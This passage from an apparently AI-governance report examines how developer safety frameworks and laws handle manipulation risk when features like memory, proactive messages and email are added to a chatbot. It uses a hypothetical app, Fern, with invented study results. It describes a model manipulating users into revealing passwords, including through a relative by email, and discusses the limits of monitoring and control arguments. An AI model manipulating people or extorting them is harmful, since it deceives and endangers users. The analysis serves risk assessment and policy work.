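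OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks only three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 after concluding that it did not meet the framework's criteria, which are reserved for harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions. OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

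Some outsiders criticised the removal at the time. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected instead that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below its "High" threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. The framework can therefore require a new assessment when the product changes, without requiring one when fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

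Persuasion does not appear to have returned to the tracked categories since then. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model.

OpenAI's framework does describe an argument that would suit Fern. Its safeguards against a misaligned model include designing the system so that the model lacks the output channels or the persistence to carry out the harm. OpenAI lists this separately from the argument that a model lacks the capability to act autonomously, which supports treating a claim that rests on missing memory or messaging as a control argument.

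Manipulation reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the document shows how its practices align with the EU Code and California's law. The framework defines harmful manipulation mainly as influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion. Blackmail by an agent acting on its own would come under loss of control, which includes autonomous conduct that would be extortion if a person did it.

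OpenAI's published document has three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The Code, however, requires every signatory to assess all four risks and to set measurable tiers based on capabilities for each. OpenAI describes the document as a summary, so the full framework may contain tiers for manipulation that the public can't see.

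OpenAI argues that monitoring after deployment may be a better defence against manipulation than testing models beforehand. This argument has some merit because monitoring can cover the actual product, with its real memory and users, which a study in a chat window can't do. Monitoring also makes outdated claims of inability less likely, because a company that doesn't rely on manipulation tests has less reason to cite them as evidence that its model can't manipulate people.

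But monitoring can detect manipulation only after it has begun, and may miss it entirely. Companion-app experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that complaints would be a poor warning. Because monitoring is itself a safeguard, OpenAI would still need evidence that it catches enough manipulation early enough.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for manipulation. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Evidence that a model doesn't tend to manipulate users can form part of the argument about misalignment, but it supports the claim that the model is trustworthy, not that it is unable to manipulate people.

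Anthropic reassesses mostly at fixed intervals. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models. It publishes a separate analysis sooner if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A new product feature doesn't lead to an early analysis.

A feature could therefore go without public analysis for about seven months. Each report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so it would miss a feature launched the day after that date, and the next report might be published six months later. A user who chatted at the average pace of the students in the study by Jain and colleagues would by then have accumulated about half a million tokens of chat history.

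The policy is stricter if a Risk Report describes a missing feature as a safeguard. Anthropic promises either to keep the safeguards described in a Risk Report in place or to track and report noteworthy changes to them. If a report gave the absence of memory as a reason for accepting some risk, Anthropic would have to disclose adding memory, though generally not until the next report.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic covers manipulation in a separate document for regulators. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, has a tiered system for evaluating capabilities, including harmful manipulation. The law seems to have made both companies address a risk for which their voluntary policies set no threshold.

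### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

A model that has had extensive further training could clearly count as a "substantially modified version." The phrase fits an unchanged model with a new memory feature much less well, because the developer has modified the app rather than the model. A regulator could argue that the model and its memory together form a new version, as under the first reading of the EU Code, but that would be harder to argue without a glossary that mentions tools.

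The law would also cover few cases of manipulation, because it concerns catastrophes. OpenAI's framework, written partly to comply with the law, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model that talked 100,000 people out of $10,000 each would cause $1 billion in losses, but these might count as 100,000 separate incidents.

The table compares how the documents would apply if a developer added memory to a product and left the weights alone.

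| Document | Coverage of manipulation | What prompts a new assessment or report | Would adding memory be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | One of four risks that signatories must assess | Anything that materially undermines the justification | Yes, if it has that effect, but the deadline is disputable |
| Google DeepMind's framework | An exploratory critical level | A later version with materially greater capabilities | Not by itself |
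| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not tracked | Several changes, including significant new features | Not for manipulation |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No threshold | A fixed schedule, or a significantly more capable model | Not by itself |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the harm is catastrophic | A new or substantially modified model | Doubtful |

### The objection about the reporting burden

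Developers object that frequent reporting is out of proportion to the risk. Their products change constantly, and OpenAI says it now releases better models more often than ever and needs evaluations that can keep up. If Fern's developer launched one feature a week and repeated its 90-day study each time, it would be running about 13 studies at once. Jain and colleagues paid $75 per participant for only two weeks. Even at that price, a year of these studies with 4,603 participants each would cost about $18 million.

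Manipulation is arguably less urgent than other dangers. Google DeepMind expects harms from manipulation to develop more slowly than some other harms and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It cites both as reasons against security measures that would greatly slow innovation. The same reasoning might justify launching a feature first and assessing it soon afterwards.

That argument is reasonable for gradual shifts in public opinion, where a developer may have time to notice a problem and correct it. It is much weaker when a model manipulates someone into revealing a password or making a bank transfer, because the harm may be complete within one conversation.

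The European Commission's Code doesn't require signatories to repeat parts of an assessment that are still appropriate, and most new features would not materially undermine a justification. Between full assessments, signatories can run lighter automated tests at points they choose, such as when a model gains a new affordance or many more users. For manipulation, these tests could use conversations with simulated users, which are cheap but less reliable than tests on people. Smaller companies may report in less detail. According to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, this part of the Code applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

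Developers can further reduce the burden of repeated assessment by first testing the model with a wide range of features enabled. If it passes, they can later add features that the study covered without running a new study.

The objection is stronger against reports at fixed intervals. A report every six months can repeat old findings when nothing has changed, or come five months after an important new feature. The Code partly avoids the first problem by letting signatories skip updates for unchanged models. Large developers should be able to manage a six-month schedule, since Anthropic has voluntarily committed to reporting at least that often.

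Rules triggered by particular changes avoid both problems, but someone has to decide which changes are material. Under the Code, the developer decides first, and if it concludes that a change involving memory is immaterial, the AI Office may not receive an updated report.

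## Deciding whether a new feature breaks the claim

Under the EU Code, the developer is the first to judge whether a new feature matters, so it needs a method it can't easily adjust to meet a launch date. Fern's claim is strict as written, because it lapses as soon as the app gains memory, outbound messages or tools. Before each launch, the developer has to work out whether it can make a new claim for the new version, and with what evidence.

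### A procedure for new features

1. List every scope condition that the feature touches. The feature's name is a poor guide. Spoken replies, for example, would break the condition that people chat with Fern in text.
2. Ask whether the feature changes what the model recalls about a person, how often it is in contact with them, who starts the contact, or what it can do besides reply. If all the answers are no and the feature touches no condition, as with a new colour scheme, record the decision and launch.
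3. Check whether existing evidence covers the new setting. It does if an earlier study included the feature in a form at least as permissive, with similar users and similar stored data.
4. Run a small screening test with the feature switched on.
5. If the evidence does not cover the feature, or the screening test finds a worrying effect, there are three options: repeat the full study, restrict the feature until existing evidence covers it, or replace the inability argument with another kind.

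A screening test can't clear a feature by itself. If 300 people take part and none reveals a password, the developer can be 99% confident only that the success rate is below about 1.5%, which is well above Fern's limit of 0.2%. The test can still find large effects cheaply and catch mistakes in the third step.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives routine testing a similar role when a manufacturer changes the software in a medical device. Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the manufacturer first judges whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it decides that the change could, it needs a new clearance even if every routine test goes well. Otherwise, it must reconsider that decision if a test gives an unexpected result.

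Google DeepMind used a screening test for Gemini 3 Pro to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, not manipulation. It ran its full set of tests on an earlier version of the model, then ran limited tests on the final version to look for changes that would call for a full re-evaluation. It did not find enough evidence to justify one. The weights had changed between those versions, whereas a developer screening a new product feature would keep the weights fixed and change the deployment setting.

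### First launch: saved memory

Fern's developer plans to launch three features, and all the results below are invented. The first saves notes about each user and adds them to every new chat. It affects the condition on memory, and also the limit on chat length, because notes let a conversation continue past 10,000 tokens. It also changes the standing instructions, which must include directions for using the notes.

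The original study doesn't cover notes that the software adds automatically, because no participant had them. Some participants pasted in old chats, but most did not.

For the screening test, the developer recruits 400 users who let it build notes from their real chats. Few people would reveal a password, so the model tries to get something easier, the name of the user's bank. It succeeds with 35% of people when it has notes about them and with 20% when it has notes about a stranger. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so personal knowledge seems to help.

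The developer wants to keep the feature, so it repeats the full study with memory on. It can't reuse the original participants, even though they already have 90 days of chats with Fern, because the researchers have told them that the model was trying to get their passwords. Among 4,603 new participants, one reveals a password. The developer can now say with 99% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.14%, which is still under the 0.2% limit, but the safety margin has shrunk from a factor of 2 to about 1.4.

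The new claim also needs a cap on the amount of stored notes, because memory keeps filling up after the study ends.

### Second launch: weekly check-in messages

Next, a product manager wants Fern to write to every user on Monday mornings. The model would use its notes to ask, for example, how last week's argument with a sister turned out. This changes how often Fern talks with people and who starts the conversation.

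Participants in the memory study opened the app at least once a week, so one more contact would add little for people like them. But none received a message they hadn't asked for. The check-ins would also reach people who had stopped using Fern, perhaps because they no longer trusted it.

This time the developer restricts the feature. Staff write one fixed greeting, and separate software sends it to everyone at the same hour, so the model doesn't write the message or choose who gets it. The model can reply only if the user opens a chat. The feature now adds little beyond regular contact, which the memory study covered. In a screening test with 300 users, those who receive the greeting are no more likely to name their bank than those who don't.

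The developer amends the claim to allow one fixed greeting a week. This avoids another 90-day study, but the feature is duller than the product manager wanted. A friendly greeting could still raise people's trust slightly, and 300 users are too few to detect a small effect. The launch may therefore have reduced the remaining margin by an unknown amount.

### Third launch: permission to send email

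The last feature lets Fern send email from the user's account, which affects many more of the claim's conditions. The recipients may be children or live in countries the study left out, and there may be far more of them than the claim's limit of 20,000 users.

The developer tests the feature in simulated inboxes, using the version of the model trained to manipulate. In several runs, the model writes to a relative of the user and persuades the relative to ask for the password. No earlier study included manipulation through a relative. Repeating the full study would be hard to justify, because the relatives never agreed to take part.

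Here the developer replaces the inability argument for email with a control argument. The mail software allows at most five messages a day, all to existing contacts, and the user has to approve each one. A filter blocks requests for passwords, and replies never reach the model. The developer then has to show that these limits work.

Fern's claim excluded people who use the app to manipulate somebody else. That exclusion was easier to defend when a fraudster had to send every message himself. With email built into the app, the developer needs to assess misuse separately.

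### When small changes add up

Suppose the developer had instead launched all three features in their original form and compared each version only with the one before. It counts a change as minor if the change would add fewer than 20 victims, assuming the model tried to get a password from all 20,000 users. The table gives invented figures for the true values, which the developer can't observe directly.

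| Version of Fern | Users who would reveal a password | Increase over previous release | Increase over assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed version | 8 | | |
| Saved memory added | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Weekly check-ins added | 24 | 10 | 16 |
| Email added | 42 | 18 | 34 |

Each launch counts as minor when compared with the previous release, but the last version exceeds the limit of 40. The increases grow because the features add to one another's effect. A check-in is more persuasive when the model has information about what to ask, and email adds another way to follow up.

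Comparing Fern with the assessed version shows that the third launch is not minor. This comparison also requires far fewer participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 8 to 42, the developer would need about 7,000 participants in each group, compared with roughly 96,000 for the rise from 8 to 14. A developer that tests each release only against the previous one will usually find no significant difference, even when the risk is rising steadily.

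The FDA recommends the cautious comparison for medical software. A manufacturer may make several changes without a new clearance, but each time it should compare the device with the version the FDA most recently cleared, and the cumulative effect can require a new submission. Similarly, a successful full study of Fern creates a new assessed configuration, so the memory study becomes the baseline for the check-ins, while the 0.2% limit stays the same.

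AI companies' published policies may not catch this kind of drift. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed how a typical developer governs AI coding agents inside the company. In the public documents, it found code review of individual changes but no feedback on how safety policies drift as those changes accumulate. The study covered internal agents, not consumer apps, and companies may have checks they don't publish.

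A fixed threshold helps because a series of small increases eventually reaches it. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, for example, are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. Such a threshold leaves room for some growth between assessments, but a product feature could use up that room sooner than expected.

### The nuclear rule on changes

Operators of US nuclear plants make a similar decision whenever they modify equipment or rewrite a procedure. Under *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59), a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations that dates from 1962, an operator must get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making a change that affects the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria.

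Four of the criteria cover whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two cover whether the change could create a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The others cover design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and departures from the established method of safety analysis.

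The criteria on new accidents and malfunctions suit manipulation best. Fern's email feature opened a route to manipulation through relatives that nobody had assessed, which would justify a review even without an estimate of how often the route works. The criterion on methods is also useful. If Fern's developer tested the original app on real people but the memory feature only on simulated ones, it couldn't safely compare the two results.

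"More than a minimal increase" is harder to apply. For radiation doses, the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) allows a change to use up at most a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. For many accidents, the total must also stay within a lower guideline. In one example, an accident would give someone at the site boundary a thyroid dose of 25 rem, against a limit of 300. A change may therefore add up to 27.5 rem, and one that adds 40 needs approval.

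The NRC judges each change against the plant as it is now, not as it was first licensed. By the same arithmetic, two changes of 20 rem each would pass, because the first raises the dose to 45 rem and the second could then add as much as 25.5 rem. The guideline for this accident is 75 rem, so such a series could not go on for long. This moving baseline works reasonably well for a reactor because engineers can recalculate the dose and keep the safety analysis up to date.

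Fern's developer can't do the equivalent calculation. If its current success rate were 0.1%, a tenth of the gap to the 0.2% limit would be 0.01 percentage points, or 2 users in 20,000. Detecting an increase that small would take about 1.6 million participants in each group.

The NRC also accepts guidance that lets operators disregard an increase that is too small or too uncertain to establish. This is reasonable where decades of engineering have made large effects easy to see. For manipulation, almost every increase is uncertain until someone runs a very large study, so nearly every feature would pass under the same guidance. Fern's developer should have to show that a feature is covered, and treat uncertainty as a reason to test.

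The rule's record-keeping requirements are easier to copy. An operator must write down why a change didn't need approval and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months. If Fern's developer kept similar records, an outsider could later check whether a series of "minor" launches had together made a major change.

NRC (2026) announced proposed reforms on July 1. One of them, in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would change the nuclear rule to let operators use quantitative risk models to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunctions is minimal, provided the NRC had accepted the model in an earlier application. No comparable model exists for manipulation. Even an estimate of the chance that someone trusts a chatbot after one conversation would be a guess.

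### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get some changes approved in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker describes its planned modifications, how it will develop and validate them, and what effects they would have. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device, and the maker can then introduce those changes without a new submission for each. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), the plan should assess the effects of the changes individually and cumulatively, and changes outside the plan still need a new submission.

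The developer could have written such a plan before Fern's first release, listing memory, check-ins and email with a study design and a pass mark for each. Setting the pass marks early makes it harder to relax them when a launch is near. Seeing the three features together might also have persuaded the developer to test the combination first, or to drop email before building it.

A plan would save Fern's developer less time than it saves many device makers. The maker of software that reads X-rays can often test an update on stored images with known diagnoses, but a manipulation study needs new participants and has to last 90 days if the claim covers 90 days. Another difference is that the FDA reviews a device maker's plan before relying on it, while Fern's developer would be approving its own plan unless it brought in an outside reviewer.

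### Safety cases that respond to live data

A change control procedure starts when somebody decides to change something. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) adapts methods from self-driving vehicles to propose a system that can also respond when conditions change by themselves. The developer links claims in the safety case to safety performance indicators, measurements with set thresholds. When new data cross a threshold, the system helps people find and revise the parts of the argument that no longer hold. The paper demonstrates the approach on a safety case template for cyberattack capabilities.

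For Fern, one indicator could be the amount of stored notes per user. If it rose above the amount in the memory study, the software would flag the claim even if nobody had launched a new feature. Other indicators could track how often users hear from Fern and how many emails it sends.

Software can measure these indicators of the deployment almost instantly, but harm takes much longer to measure. A car can record hard braking within a second, while someone who has been talked into a bad decision may never realise it. Suppose Fern's monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each case in which the model gets a password, independently of the others. Seven people would have to reveal a password before the developer was more likely than not to have caught even one case. Monitoring might never detect gradual changes in someone's opinions.

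A dynamic safety case for manipulation should therefore have strict thresholds for memory, contact and access, and should not treat a lack of reported harm as reassuring. The case also depends on the original argument being sound. If the developer never considered manipulation through relatives, it would have no indicator to detect it. Cârlan and colleagues stress that getting the initial argument right still matters most, particularly for severe risks.

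Someone must also have the authority to act on a warning. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents name someone who can expand a deployment but nobody who can narrow it. Fern's developer should name a person who can switch off memory or email without the product team's consent.

### Google's assistant since November 2025

Google's assistant has gained many of these features since Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in a chat window in November 2025.

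| Date | Feature | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 14, 2026 | Personal Intelligence, an optional feature in a US test release | Gemini could draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data |
| May 2026 | Daily Brief, for US subscribers | Gemini prepared a briefing each morning |
| May 2026 | Gemini Spark, an agent that runs in the cloud | Gemini could work while the user was away, draft emails and follow recurring workflows |
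| August 26, 2026 | New features in Gemini Live, the spoken assistant | Users could reach Spark, Daily Brief and Personal Intelligence by voice, and manage Gmail |
| October 8, 2026 | A general work agent, for selected business customers | The agent could keep context across devices and work in Slack and Microsoft 365 |
| November 17, 2026 | Tasks in Gemini, free in six countries | More people could have Gemini complete tasks for them |

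Woodward presented the January launch as a step towards a more "proactive" Gemini, as did Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches* (2026). Android Authority reported in May that Google planned to let Spark make purchases in the following months. *Gemini Live is learning to walk the walk after talking the talk* (Oberoi, 2026) describes the August changes. *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) covers the October agent, which will have its own Gmail account according to *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (Hale, 2026). *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced the November expansion and closer links to Google's office apps.

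Under the procedure for Fern, Personal Intelligence changes what the model recalls, Daily Brief changes who starts the contact, and Spark changes what the model can do. The October agent also has its own account. Within a year of the November test, Google had announced some form of every feature the test lacked, though not all in one product or for the same users. Spark also launched on different weights, those of Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the Gemini 3 Pro result wouldn't have covered it even without the new features.

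Google does not appear to have published a new manipulation assessment in response to any of these launches. Its later result for Gemini 3.1 Pro came from assessing a new model and doesn't mention these features. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's page on its safety framework still listed only Gemini 3 Pro under its safety reports. The report on Gemini 4 Argon, another new model, followed in October.

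Google may have tested some of these features internally, since companies don't publish every test they run. But a user of Spark or Daily Brief can't tell which manipulation result, if any, applies to the product. Google could fix this by stating in each launch announcement which test is relevant and which features were on during the test.
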